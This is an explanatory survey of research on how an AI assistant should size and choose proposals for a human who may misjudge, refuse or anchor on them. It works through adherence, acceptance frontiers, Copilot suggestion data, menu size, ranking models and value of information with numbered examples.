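Her usual treatment is worth 0.50, so the assistant should recommend the new one only if she follows its advice more than 95% of the time. Otherwise she is too likely to start the treatment and then mishandle it. Similarly, a programmer might accept the first half of a migration to a new payment library and refuse the second half, leaving her code worse than if the assistant had never mentioned the library.

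Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring this problem has no upper limit. They also prove that an assistant can avoid this loss if it knows θ and what the person does without advice. The best advice for her actual adherence level never leaves her worse off on average than her own habits, because the assistant can always recommend those habits. When θ is close enough to 1, the best advice is the same as for someone who always follows advice.

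The adherence level below which the ideal plan stops being the best advice depends on the person's habits. In a simulated maintenance problem, a machine wears out through several stages and an operator decides when to repair it. If the operator's habit was never to repair, the ideal repair schedule remained the best advice down to an adherence level of 0.88. Below that, recommending it could lose up to 13% of the achievable return. If the operator already repaired the machine when it broke down, the loss was at most about 0.5% for adherence levels above 0.35, and at most 4% below that.

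A person's departures from advice can also help. In the doctor's example, suppose her own follow-up to the new treatment is better than the one the assistant recommends. If she follows advice half the time, the expected result is 0.78, compared with 0.55 if she always follows it and 0.50 if she never does. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which overrides had mixed effects. Merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode 71% of a system's recommendations. Their overrides lowered profitability by 5.8% overall but raised it for products at the growth stage, perhaps because the system had little sales history for them.

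The best evidence they cite for adjusting advice comes from Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends a box size for each order. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendations for orders where they expected workers to overrule the algorithm more than half the time. Workers then departed from the recommendations 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%. The fall in packing time matters more, because an assistant could reduce overrides just by recommending whatever people were already going to do.

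### How large a change to propose

The evaluability model can describe a judge who accepts small changes more readily than large ones, which a constant adherence level can't. Zhu and colleagues call the boundary where the gain just equals the checking penalty the *acceptance frontier*. The judge will probably refuse proposals beyond it.

In one of their illustrations, a change at distance d gains d units, the penalty is half the square of the distance, and β is 1. The expected-value rule then gives:

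| Distance | Gain | Penalty | Chance she accepts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

She is most likely to accept a change at distance 1, but the best single offer is at distance 2, even though she will refuse it half the time. This offer lies exactly on the frontier only because of the numbers chosen. If she judged more accurately, the best offer would be inside the frontier, because she would more reliably refuse anything past it.

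An assistant can usually make more than one proposal, so it can also divide a large change into steps. Zhu and colleagues test this in their simulation with four possible designs, laid out as a two-step corridor that splits into four branches of four steps each. The user starts at the beginning of the corridor and wants to reach the end of one branch, but the assistant doesn't know which. It can make up to five proposals, each for any point, and she moves to that point only if she accepts.

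In the main version of the task, each step along the corridor is worth 0.75 to her, each step along her preferred branch 2, and each step along a wrong branch −3. Her sharpness is 1, and the penalty is ρ times the square of the distance. The table shows her chance of accepting various first proposals, assuming the assistant has the right branch.

| First proposal | Distance | Gain | Chance at ρ = 0.18 | Chance at ρ = 0.30 |
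|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the corridor | 2 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| First point on her branch | 3 | 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Second point | 4 | 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Third point | 5 | 7.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Her goal | 6 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

At ρ = 0.30, the goal has a penalty of 0.3 × 36 = 10.8 against a gain of 9.5, so she accepts it only 21% of the time. If the assistant proposes it twice, she reaches it with probability 1 − 0.79² ≈ 38%. The assistant could instead use the two proposals to move her three steps at a time, with a penalty of 2.7 for each move. The first move gains 3.5, so she accepts it 69% of the time. The second gains 6, so she accepts it 96% of the time. With this plan, she reaches the goal 67% of the time.

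The squared penalty explains the difference. Two moves of three steps have a total penalty of 5.4, half that of a single move of six steps, while the total gain is the same. But shorter moves aren't always better, since each one gives her another chance to refuse. If the assistant proposed one step at a time, with one try at each, she would accept all six steps to the goal only 19% of the time.

The right distance also depends on how many proposals remain. With only one left, the third point on her branch has the highest expected value, 0.50 × 7.5 = 3.75. With two left, starting with the first point is better, because if she accepts it, the goal is easy to propose next.

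### Results in the corridor

The 67% figure applies when the assistant knows which branch she wants. In the simulations, it had to infer this from her answers. Zhu and colleagues compared several assistants over 200 runs each, at ρ = 0.30. Two applied the expected-value rule to one proposal at a time. The first assumed that every user had ρ = 0.18, while the second estimated each user's ρ and β from her answers. The main planner also estimated both, but it looked two proposals ahead and considered how her first answer would change its beliefs.

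| Assistant | Runs that reached her goal | Average final value |
|---|---|---|
| Random proposals | 9.5% | 3.51 |
| One step ahead, same checking cost for everyone | 20.0% | 1.90 |
| One step ahead, checking cost learned | 21.5% | 2.84 |
| Main two-step planner | 51.5% | 5.62 |
| Two steps ahead, told everything about her | 99.0% | 9.41 |

The one-step assistants did badly because they kept proposing the far end of a branch. The first such proposal had a one-in-four chance of being on the right branch and then a 21% chance of acceptance, or about 5% overall. The simulated acceptance rates were close to this, at 3.5% and 5.0%. Even random proposals led to a higher average value, because some were small improvements that the user accepted.

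Besides looking only one step ahead, both assistants initially underestimated how hard it was for her to check a distant proposal. The first assumed a level of difficulty at which she would accept her goal 95% of the time, and the second began with a range of possible levels centred on nearly the same value. With the true difficulty and even odds on the four branches, the one-step rule scores the far end of a branch 0.51 and the point just before it 0.94. An assistant with an accurate estimate of the difficulty would therefore have proposed a nearer point first, even if it still looked only one step ahead.

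When checking was easier, at ρ = 0.18, the main planner did no better than the one-step assistants. A single jump to the right goal was likely to succeed, so breaking it into parts had little benefit. The planner's advantage also disappeared as the shared corridor became more valuable, since generic steps could provide most of what the user wanted.

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report results for a simpler two-step planner. It learned from the user's real answers, but when planning it ignored what it might learn from her next one. It reached the goal in 76.5% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the main planner. With 200 runs each, the gap is much too large to be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary proposals in this task already produce informative answers, so planning for information is partly redundant.

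That explains why the extra calculation might not help, but not why the results were so much worse with it. One possible reason is that the main planner looked only two proposals ahead in a task that allowed five, so it could misjudge how much an answer would be worth later. The success of both planners supports looking ahead and accounting for the effort of checking, but the evidence for planning around what an answer will reveal comes from a different task.

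The simulated user answered according to the same formula that the planners used to predict her answers, so the results show what an assistant should do if the evaluability model is right, without testing whether it is.

### Inferring a bias or assuming one

De Peuter and Kaski's simulations show how much an assistant can gain by inferring a person's biases. In the day-trip task, a person chooses among 100 sights that differ in location, admission price and topics. The trip can last at most 12 hours, including walking time. About half the simulated people were anchored, so they never considered sights far from their current route. The assistant recommended one change at a time and inferred the person's tastes and whether she was anchored.

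The experiments compared this advising assistant with several that made the changes themselves. One first watched the person plan unaided, another first asked her to compare pairs of trips, and a third handed control back to her when it was unsure. Each action she took and each question she answered counted as one interaction. Over 75 runs, the advising assistant led to significantly better trips than all the others from the 18th interaction onwards. It started slowly because every change needed her agreement. A hybrid that could also edit the trip directly was ahead after 8 interactions, partly because it could add sights that an anchored person would have refused to consider.

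De Peuter and Kaski also tested two assistants that didn't infer whether a person was anchored, to find out how much that inference contributed. One assumed that nobody was anchored, the other that everybody was. The original assistant did significantly better than both after 11 interactions. Before that, the inference made no difference, because attractive sights close to the route were good recommendations for anybody. Once those ran out, the assistant that assumed nobody was anchored would recommend distant sights to people who refused to consider them, and the other would withhold such sights from people who would have liked them.

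In the inventory task, the simulated manager decides how much of three products to make in each of 50 periods. The manager's bias is optimism or pessimism about demand. The scores below are total rewards averaged over 20 runs, with later rewards discounted.

| Assistance | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Advice, assuming the manager is pessimistic | 173.3 |
| Advice, assuming no bias | 175.5 |
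| Advice, assuming the manager is optimistic | 179.9 |
| Advice, inferring the bias | 185.5 |
| Full automation, given the true reward | 187.6 |

Inferring the bias was significantly better than assuming one, but most of the improvement came from having any advice. An assistant that assumed no bias raised the reward by 51.8, and inferring the bias added another 10.0. The assistant that inferred the bias did nearly as well as full automation with the true reward, without being told what the manager wanted.

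De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice over automation to the person's ability to reject bad suggestions, but they add that this protects her only if she tends to reject them. Their day-trip simulation ensured this tendency by setting the sharpness of her judgement of advice to ten times that of her own search for ideas. A real traveller might well be better at judging suggestions than at thinking of them, but the experiment doesn't show that the difference is so large.

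### Evidence from programmers

Programmers' responses to code suggestions provide some evidence about real judges. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied GitHub Copilot, which shows suggested code in grey when a programmer pauses. The programmer can press a key to accept the suggestion or keep typing to reject it.

They measure the value of a suggestion by the time it saves. A programmer who sees one first spends time reading it. If she accepts it, she may also have to edit it, and if she rejects it, she still has to write the code herself. Showing the suggestion saves time on average only if

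P(accept) > (reading time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

This is the expected-value rule with the cost of her attention included. Suppose she needs 60 seconds to write a piece of code, 20 seconds to edit the suggested version and 8 seconds to read it, and she doesn't have to wait. The suggestion then saves time if she accepts it more than 8/40, or 20%, of the time. If reading it takes 20 seconds, the threshold rises to 50%. (Waiting counts only if she has stopped to wait for the suggestion.)

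Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate these times well enough to use the full formula. Their best predictor of reading time explained only 13% of the variation in it. They therefore predicted only acceptance, and tested a system that would hide any suggestion whose predicted chance of acceptance was too low. The data came from 535 Microsoft programmers, who saw about 169,000 suggestions over two weeks and accepted about one in five.

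A cautious version of the system would have hidden 25% of suggestions, 95% of which programmers had rejected. A more aggressive version would have hidden 53%, 91% of which they had rejected. Programmers rejected most suggestions overall, so hiding even a small number of accepted ones removes a noticeable share of them. By these figures, the cautious version would have hidden about 6% of all accepted suggestions, and the aggressive version about 20%.

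Mozannar and colleagues estimate that the aggressive version would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expect this is an overestimate. Subtracting the accepted suggestions that it would have hidden gives 38%. Hiding suggestions can't make anyone accept more of them, so a higher rate isn't a benefit in itself. The benefit would be the reading time saved, minus the time lost because programmers never saw some useful suggestions. The study reanalysed old data, so it couldn't measure either.

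A smaller study by the same researchers supports the idea that acceptance depends on the judge's situation as well as on the proposal. Twenty-one programmers reviewed their recorded sessions and labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking about their code. A model that predicted whether they had accepted each suggestion was 62% accurate without these labels and 84% accurate with them. An assistant that has access only to the code will therefore misinterpret many rejections, because programmers may accept or reject the same suggestion depending on whether they are ready to look at it.

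Mozannar and colleagues also examined what happens when an assistant picks the suggestion with the highest predicted chance of acceptance. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions and cut each solution off at every possible point, so the candidates ranged from its first fragment to the whole answer. When the model was given the problem and at least one line of the solution, the candidate it scored highest ended within the first fifth of the text for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was the first fragment, which could be a single word.

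Every candidate in this test was correct, even if incomplete, so differences in quality can't explain the model's preference. A short fragment has fewer places for errors, so it is easier to accept, but it saves very little typing. If a whole function would save 60 seconds and has a 30% chance of acceptance, it saves 18 seconds on average. If its first line would save 8 seconds and has a 60% chance, it saves 4.8 seconds on average. The test is limited because no programmer saw the fragments, and the model had learned from Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short.

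The data came from the August 2022 version of Copilot, and most of its suggestions probably took seconds to read, so the data are weak evidence about how programmers judge a nine-hundred-line rewrite.

### Judges who accept what they cannot check

Some judges, like the reader of the 200-step proof, accept proposals they can't check. In the acceptance formula, σ(β × gain + λ), their default λ is positive instead of negative.

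In this example, a large change is again worth either 4 or −4 to the programmer, with β = 1. The table compares her responses when she can check it easily (λ = 0), when she rejects by default (λ = −5) and when she accepts by default (λ = 5). The last column shows the lowest probability of a good change at which the assistant should offer it, ignoring the time she spends reading.

| Judge | Accepts if good | Accepts if bad | Expected gain at even odds | Offer if the chance it is good exceeds |
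|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can check it easily | 98% | 2% | 1.93 | 2% |
| Rejects by default | 27% | 0.01% | 0.54 | 0.05% |
| Accepts by default | 99.99% | 73% | 0.54 | 42% |

When good and bad changes are equally likely, rejecting by default and accepting by default give the same expected gain of 0.54, because missing most of the good changes loses as much as letting in most of the bad ones. Making the change easy to check would raise that gain to 1.93 in both cases. Splitting a rewrite into parts the judge can read is therefore useful whichever way she leans, as long as the parts can stand alone.

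The judge's default matters much more when the assistant can't make the change easier to check. If she rejects by default, the assistant can propose almost anything, because she will hardly ever accept a bad change and the main downside is the time she spends checking. If she accepts by default, she will filter out very few bad changes, so the assistant has to be fairly confident that the change is good.

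An assistant can do serious harm if it is wrong about whether she accepts or rejects changes she can't check. Suppose it thinks a change has a 10% chance of being good and assumes that she rejects what she can't check. It expects an average gain of 0.11 units from offering the change, so the offer looks worthwhile. If she actually accepts by default, the offer loses her 2.2 units on average. Wrongly assuming that she accepts by default is less harmful. The assistant will withhold some changes that she could have benefited from, but in this example she never misses out on more than about 0.45 units from a single offer.

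An assistant that maximises acceptance would do worse still, even if it knew exactly what each change was worth. It might have to choose between a small patch that gains 0.5, which she can check easily, and a large change that loses 4, which she accepts by default. She accepts the patch 62% of the time and the harmful change 73% of the time, so the assistant offers the harmful change. Under the expected-value rule, the patch is worth 0.3 and the harmful change −2.9, so the assistant would offer the patch.

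We can't tell from the Copilot data which default programmers have. They rejected about four suggestions in five, but many of those suggestions may have been bad or badly timed. The default also depends on the tool's design. In Copilot, ignoring a suggestion rejects it, so rejection takes no effort. In a tool that applied changes unless the user stopped it, ignoring a change would mean accepting it. The same programmer could then have a negative default in the first tool and a positive one in the second, and an assistant that learned her habits in the first would be badly wrong about her in the second.

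## How many options to offer

An assistant that is unsure what the programmer wants can show her several proposals and let her pick. Offering several makes it more likely that one is what she wants, but it also gives her more ways to choose badly.

### When the assistant knows her values

In a simple example, an assistant can offer a judge up to three options, worth 3, 2 and 0. She follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and we assume for now that she has to pick something. If the assistant offers only the best option, she gets 3. If it offers the best two, she picks the better one 73% of the time and gets 2.73 on average. If it offers all three, she gets 2.64 on average. The assistant already knew which option was best, so the others only gave her chances to err.

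Usually she can also refuse every option. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) treats "none of the above" as one more item on the menu. If refusing means keeping her present code, the option worth 0, then offering only the option worth 3 yields 2.86 on average, and adding the option worth 2 lowers the average to 2.64.

Under the Boltzmann rule, adding an option to a menu helps only if the option is worth more than the menu's current average. The new option takes the same proportion of choices from every existing option, so the new average lies between the old average and the new option's value. For example, an option worth 2 can't improve a menu that already yields 2.86.

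The test gives an awkward result for the patch, the one-file reorganisation and the rewrite. Zhu and colleagues' evaluability model covers one proposal at a time, but it extends to menus if the odds of choosing each proposal over the present code stay the same when other proposals are offered. For a programmer who cares about structure, those odds are 19 to 1 for the patch, 4 to 1 for the reorganisation and 1 to 9 for the rewrite.

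| Menu (she can also keep her present code) | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Reorganisation | 4.00 |
| Reorganisation and rewrite | 4.07 |
| Reorganisation and patch | 3.21 |
| All three | 3.23 |

Offering the patch alongside the reorganisation leads to a worse result on average. The patch is worth less, but it is so much easier to read that she picks it 79% of the time when she sees both. Adding the rewrite helps slightly, by 0.07, because she rarely picks it but gains a lot when she does. That gain would probably not be worth the time she spends looking at nine hundred lines.

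### When the assistant is unsure

Now suppose she has to take one of two options, A and B. With probability p, she values A at 3 and B at 0. Otherwise, the values are reversed. Let p be at least one half, so A is at least as likely as B to be her favourite.

If the assistant offers only A, she gets 3p on average. If it offers both, she picks the one she prefers with probability σ(3β), whichever it is, and gets 3σ(3β). Offering both is therefore better exactly when

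σ(3β) > p

The assistant should let the user choose if she is more likely to recognise the right option than the assistant is to guess it. At p = 0.9, this requires 3β > log 9, or β above about 0.73. Offering A alone yields 2.70, while offering both yields 2.86 if β = 1 but only 2.45 if β = 0.5. A similar comparison applies when an assistant decides whether to act without asking.

The condition is this simple only because the two possible mistakes lose the same amount of value. Suppose the less likely programmer values B at 10 instead of 3, with p still at 0.9 and β at 0.5. Offering A alone still yields 2.70, but offering both now yields 3.20. Offering both does better because the unlikely case is worth more, and because a Boltzmann judge is much less likely to make a mistake that loses 10 units than one that loses 3. An option can therefore be worth offering even when the assistant thinks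 she probably won't want it.

Uncertainty also changes the result for the patch and the reorganisation. If the programmer is equally likely to care about structure or to want only the bug fixed, offering the patch alone gains 2.85 on average, offering the reorganisation alone gains about 2.4, and offering both gains 3.03. The assistant should offer both until it is about 72% sure that she cares about structure. Above that level, the patch mostly distracts her, and the assistant should offer only the reorganisation.

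### The expected value of a menu

These calculations all use one quantity, which Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, call the *expected utility of selection*. For a menu S, it is

EUS(S) = Σ P(w) Σ P(she picks x | w) × v(x | w)

The first sum is over the sets of values w that the programmer might have, and the second is over the options x on the menu. For each w, the assistant works out what she would pick and what that would be worth to her, then averages the results over all w.

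Adding a third option shows how this differs from listing the options with the highest average values. She is still equally likely to prefer A or B, but there is now also a compromise, C, worth 2 to her in either case. C has the highest average value, since A and B average 1.5 each.

| Menu | Faultless judge | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A and C | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.87 |
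| A and B | 3.00 | 2.86 | 1.94 |
| A, B and C | 3.00 | 2.64 | 1.96 |

A list of the two options with the highest averages would contain C and one of the others. A reasonably careful judge does better with A and B, because one of them is exactly what she wants. Viappiani and Boutilier describe a good menu as diverse, meaning that its options suit the different preferences she might have. Options with different features don't make a menu diverse if the same programmer would want all of them. Ranking by average value gives the best menu of a fixed size if she picks at random. But a judge that careless should get only one option, and in this example C alone is the best offer whenever β is below 0.23.

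Viappiani and Boutilier compare several error models. If the judge never errs, adding an option can't lower a menu's value. Each option also adds less the more the menu already contains, a property called *submodularity*. Submodularity still holds if she picks each inferior option with a small fixed probability, but adding an option can then lower the menu's value. If that probability is 5% for each inferior option, she picks the best of two options 95% of the time but the best of ten only 55% of the time.

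Boltzmann choice doesn't have the property. With β = 1, adding an option worth 3 to a menu that contains only an option worth 2 raises the average value of her choice by 0.73. If the menu also contains an option worth 0, the same addition raises the average by 0.87, because it also makes her less likely to choose the option worth 0.

The harm from Boltzmann errors is limited, however. When two options differ by z units, the average loss compared with faultless choice is

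z / (1 + exp(βz))

A larger gap between the two options makes a mistake worse but less likely. At β = 1, the average loss is greatest when the gap is about 1.28 units, where the programmer picks the worse option 22% of the time and loses 0.28 units on average. No possible programmer loses more than this on average, so the same limit holds when the assistant is unsure which programmer it has.

Viappiani and Boutilier show that the limit for longer menus depends only on the number of options and β. The worst case occurs when all the inferior options are tied. At β = 1, the limit is 0.46 units for three options and 1.10 for ten. The limit is inversely proportional to β, so a judge with β = 0.2 could lose up to 1.39 units on a menu of two. For the assistant that is 90% sure of A, a second option could add at most 0.3 units, so even the small loss at β = 1 cancels half of that gain.

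### Building a menu one option at a time

With 1,000 candidate patches, there are about 166 million possible menus of three. A *greedy* method avoids checking them all by starting with the option that has the highest average value, then repeatedly adding whichever option most raises the expected utility of selection. This takes about 3,000 evaluations.

For a faultless judge, the greedy menu is worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best menu of the same size. In the example with A, B and C, the greedy method picks C first and then A or B, for a total value of 2.50. The best pair is worth 3.00, so the greedy pair is worth 83% of the best.

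The guarantee requires the menu's value to be submodular, never to fall when an option is added, and never to be negative. De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, state the guarantee for costs, which they treat as negative values. That version can't be right, because if the best menu led to a cost of 100, the greedy menu would have to cost no more than 63, which is less than the best possible. Measuring each option by how much it saves compared with some fixed, expensive alternative repairs the statement.

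De Toni and colleagues apply the greedy method to Boltzmann judges by choosing the menu as if the judge were faultless, then relying on the fact that her errors cause only a limited loss. This is a reasonable way to fill a menu of a given size, but it can't determine the size. Another option never hurts a faultless judge, so the method gives no reason to stop adding them. It would build the menu of A, B and C, which is worth less than A and B to a judge with β = 1. An assistant should therefore use the method to build menus of several sizes, recalculate the value of each with the judge's errors included, and offer the best.

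De Toni and colleagues tested a system that helped simulated people who had received an unfavourable automated decision, such as a refused loan. It looked for the set of changes that would reverse the decision with the least effort for each person. Before recommending a plan, it showed the person up to ten menus of two or four plans and learned from their choices. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 is the ideal plan for that person and 1 is the plan based on average preferences.

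After ten menus, regret on one dataset ranged from about 0.09, with simulated people who made no errors and four options, to about 0.40, with Boltzmann errors and two options. On the other dataset it ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45. Four options generally did better than two under both error models. This is weak evidence for longer menus, because regret depends on the system's final recommendation, and a larger menu can improve that by giving the system more information even if people choose from it badly. The simulated people also judged four plans as accurately as two, whereas a real person with ten minutes would have half as long for each plan.

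### Combining two imperfect rankings

So far, the assistant has known how uncertain it is, but it might instead have a ranking of the options that is wrong in places. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies this case, using the example of a doctor who has to choose the right label for a medical record. An algorithm ranks all n labels and shows her only its top k. She has to choose from these, and she picks the one she ranks highest. If k is 1, the algorithm makes the decision alone, and if k is n, the doctor makes it alone.

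Both rankings follow the *Mallows model*. It counts how many pairs of items a ranking puts in the wrong order, and gives each ranking a probability proportional to

exp(−φ × number of wrongly ordered pairs)

A higher accuracy φ makes rankings with many errors rarer. With three items and φ = 1, the correct order has weight 1. The two orders with one pair wrong have weight 0.368 each, the two with two pairs wrong have 0.135 each, and the fully reversed order has 0.050, for a total of 2.056 across all six orders. The best item comes first in the correct order and in one of the orders with one pair wrong, so either party alone finds it with probability 1.368 / 2.056, or 66.5%.

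Now let the assistant show its top two to a programmer with the same accuracy.

| What the assistant shows | How often | How often she then picks the best item | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and second-best | 66.5% | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| Best and worst | 24.5% | 84.4% | 20.7% |
| Second-best and worst | 9.0% | Never | 0% |

Together, the person and the assistant find the best item 69.3% of the time, more often than either does alone. In 18.6% of cases, she corrects the assistant by choosing the best item when it had ranked that item second. In 15.9% of cases, she passes over the best item even though the assistant had ranked it first.

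Donahue and colleagues prove that showing two items always helps when the person and the assistant are equally accurate and make independent errors, for any total number of items. They pair each case where the person corrects the assistant's first choice with a case where the person rejects a correct first choice. To get the second case from the first, they swap the positions of the best item and the assistant's top-ranked item in both rankings. This removes exactly one error from the assistant's ranking and adds at least one to the person's. The second case is therefore never more likely than the first, and in some pairs it is less likely. Simulations with Gaussian errors in perceived value, ten items in total and two shown gave the same result.

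The benefit can disappear when one party is more accurate than the other, and the gap needed for that depends on which party is better. With three items, two of them shown, and an assistant whose accuracy is 1, the programmer does better with the shortlist than alone until her own accuracy reaches about 1.31. If her accuracy is 1, the assistant gains from her judgement only until its own accuracy reaches about 1.14. At 1.3, the assistant would find the best item 74.2% of the time by itself, but the two would find it only 71.4% of the time if she chose between its top two.

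Donahue and colleagues explain that an assistant only has to get the best item onto the shortlist. Once it nearly always does, further accuracy is of little use, while the person's accuracy still determines the final pick. If finding the best item is all that matters, an assistant that is clearly better than its user at ranking should therefore offer one option. But this standard counts a near-best choice as a complete failure. Measured by value instead, the 15.9% of spoiled choices may lose very little.

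### When she follows the assistant's order

The result requires the two rankings to be independent. They won't be if both parties rely on the same information, or if the programmer sees the assistant's order before she has formed her own. Donahue and colleagues call the second case *anchoring*, which here means adopting someone else's ranking and not a reluctance to make large changes. They replace the number of wrongly ordered pairs in her ranking with a weighted average:

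(1 − a) × (pairs that differ from the true order) + a × (pairs that differ from the assistant's order)

She judges independently when a = 0, and when a = 1 she treats the assistant's ranking as the truth and departs from it only by mistake. The table gives the results for the same three items when the assistant shows two of them and both accuracies are set to 1.

| Strength of anchoring (a) | Best item found |
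|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% |
| 1 | 55.2% |
| Assistant alone | 66.5% |

In this example, even weak anchoring removes the benefit. Donahue and colleagues prove that full anchoring always makes the pair worse than the assistant alone, regardless of their accuracies or how many options it offers her. When fully anchored, she contributes no information, so her departures from the assistant's order only add errors. In simulations with five items, they found that the pair could still beat either party alone if anchoring was weak or the menu was short. They suggest that a strongly anchored person may do best with a single option, which means letting the assistant decide.

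The assistant could also hide its ranking by shuffling the options and not marking a favourite, which would give the programmer less to anchor on. But if she reads only the first two of five patches, she will see the assistant's favourite only 40% of the time. Shuffling therefore suits short menus, which she is likely to read in full.

### A different size for each case

A system can offer more options when it is less certain. *Conformal prediction* does this by showing a set of answers chosen to contain the right one with a specified probability, such as 95%. Donahue and colleagues cite research in this area by Straitouri and others, and note that such methods often choose the set by predicting how the person will pick from it.

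That prediction matters because a set that usually contains the right answer may not be the easiest to choose from. Suppose a doctor picks the right label 90% of the time when it is one of two options, 80% when it is one of three, and 75% when it is one of four. The table shows how often she ends up with the right label when the system shows its most likely labels.

| System's probabilities for the four labels | 1 shown | 2 shown | 3 shown | 4 shown |
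|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 97% | 88% | 79% | 75% |
| 60%, 30%, 8%, 2% | 60% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| 25% each | 25% | 45% | 60% | 75% |

In the middle row, a system designed for 95% coverage would show the doctor three labels, although she does better with two. She should get one label in the first row and all four in the last.

Her accuracy figures are invented, so a designer would have to measure real users' accuracy. It may also vary between sets of the same size, since some wrong labels are much easier to mistake for the right one than others.

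### Menus that give the person power

All these answers depend on what the assistant believes the person wants. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes an assistant that forms no such belief. Heitzig and Potham argue that people's preferences change and that nobody can identify them reliably from behaviour. Their assistant tries to increase a person's power, which they define as her ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whichever she turns out to have.

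To measure power, they take each possible goal g and work out V(g), the probability that she would achieve it if she wanted it. Her power, in bits, is then

log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where ζ (zeta) expresses a preference for reliability. With ζ = 1, two goals that she could each achieve half the time count as much as one that she could achieve for certain. With ζ = 2, each of those uncertain goals counts for only a quarter, so it takes four of them to match one certain goal.

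Suppose each option on a menu of k fulfils a different goal, and she chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with a value of 1 for the option that fulfils her goal and 0 for the rest. She picks the right option with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + k − 1). Her power is therefore the logarithm of

k × [exp(β) / (exp(β) + k − 1)]^ζ

The first factor grows with each option, while the second shrinks because she makes more mistakes. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(exp(β) + k − 1), so the best menu size is about

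k = (exp(β) − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best number of options is 6.4 before rounding, and comparing six with seven shows that six is better. People who judge options more accurately should get more of them, about 19 at β = 3 and ζ = 2. A stronger preference for reliability reduces the number, to about three at β = 2 and ζ = 3. As ζ approaches 1, the best number grows without limit.

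The next table compares this with an assistant that maximises expected value. It gives the chance that a person with one of 20 possible goals and β = 2 gets what she wants.

| Options shown | All 20 goals equally likely | Assistant 90% sure of one goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 6 | 18% | 55% |
| 20 | 28% | 28% |

An assistant that maximises value should show all 20 options in the first case and one in the second. Under the power measure, the best number is six in both. That is fewer than 20 in the first case because ζ = 2 penalises a menu from which she picks correctly only 28% of the time. It is more than one in the second because the measure counts every goal equally, even goals that the assistant thinks she almost certainly doesn't have.

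Those extra options reduce her chance of success from 90% to 55%, which is a large loss if the assistant's 90% is accurate. But an assistant that shows only one option in effect chooses her goal for her, and it may have based the 90% on an error model that was wrong about her earlier refusals. Heitzig and Potham derive their general formula for menu size mathematically. Their experiment, in which a simulated robot learned to unlock a door for a simulated person, didn't test it.

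## Proposals chosen for what the answer reveals

An assistant with several turns left can use one of them to learn more about the person. That proposal may not help her much, but her answer can improve later proposals.

### What an answer is worth

Vendrov and colleagues measure this benefit with the *expected value of information*. The assistant works out its best next offer after each possible answer, averages the values of those offers, and subtracts the value of the best offer it could make without asking:

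value of information = Σ P(answer) × (value of best offer after that answer) − (value of best offer now)

In their version, the person accepts whatever the system finally recommends. If she can refuse, a proposal's value is its gain multiplied by her chance of accepting it.

When the programmer is equally likely to care about structure or to want only the bug fixed, the best offer is the patch, worth 2.85. Suppose the assistant first proposes a small reorganisation elsewhere in the project, which she accepts with probability 0.80 if she cares about structure and 0.30 if she doesn't. After a "yes", the assistant is 73% sure that she cares about structure, so it should offer the one-file reorganisation, which is then worth 3.14. After a "no", it should still offer the patch. The average is 0.55 × 3.14 + 0.45 × 2.85 = 3.01, so her answer is worth 0.16, not counting the value of the first change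 itself.

An answer has value only if it could change what the assistant does next. Suppose one kind of programmer would accept the probe 60% of the time and the other 40%. The assistant's belief would move to 60% or 40%, but it needs to be about 64% sure before it gives up the patch, so neither answer would change its proposal. Vendrov and colleagues object to methods that simply maximise information for this reason. Finding out whether the programmer indents with tabs or spaces may settle an uncertainty without improving the next proposal.

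Two such probes can together be worth about 0.05, because if she says yes to both, the belief reaches 0.69 and the reorganisation becomes the better offer. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first.

Zhu and colleagues prove that information at least sets a ceiling on value:

value of information ≤ M × √(I / 2)

Here I is the average KL divergence between the assistant's beliefs after and before the answer, and M is the most that the value of later proposals can change as those beliefs change. An answer that carries no information is therefore worthless, and even an informative one may be nearly worthless. In the first example, the ceiling is 0.82 and the actual value is 0.16.

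### Questions that are a coin toss

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that the question whose answer an assistant finds hardest to predict can be a poor one to ask, because the person may struggle to answer it. For example, a household robot is learning how fast a person would like it to reach for plates, and it considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. If it asks whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a correct answer would rule out half the range. But she can't tell the two speeds apart, so her answer will be close to random.

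A popular method called volume removal picks questions by how many possible preferences the answer should rule out. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same option twice gets the highest possible score under this method. The score is higher when the answer is harder to predict, and a choice between identical options is as hard to predict as possible. They argue that the method works in practice only because the search usually settles on some other question first.

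Their replacement subtracts the person's own uncertainty:

information = (uncertainty about her answer) − (average uncertainty about it if her values were known)

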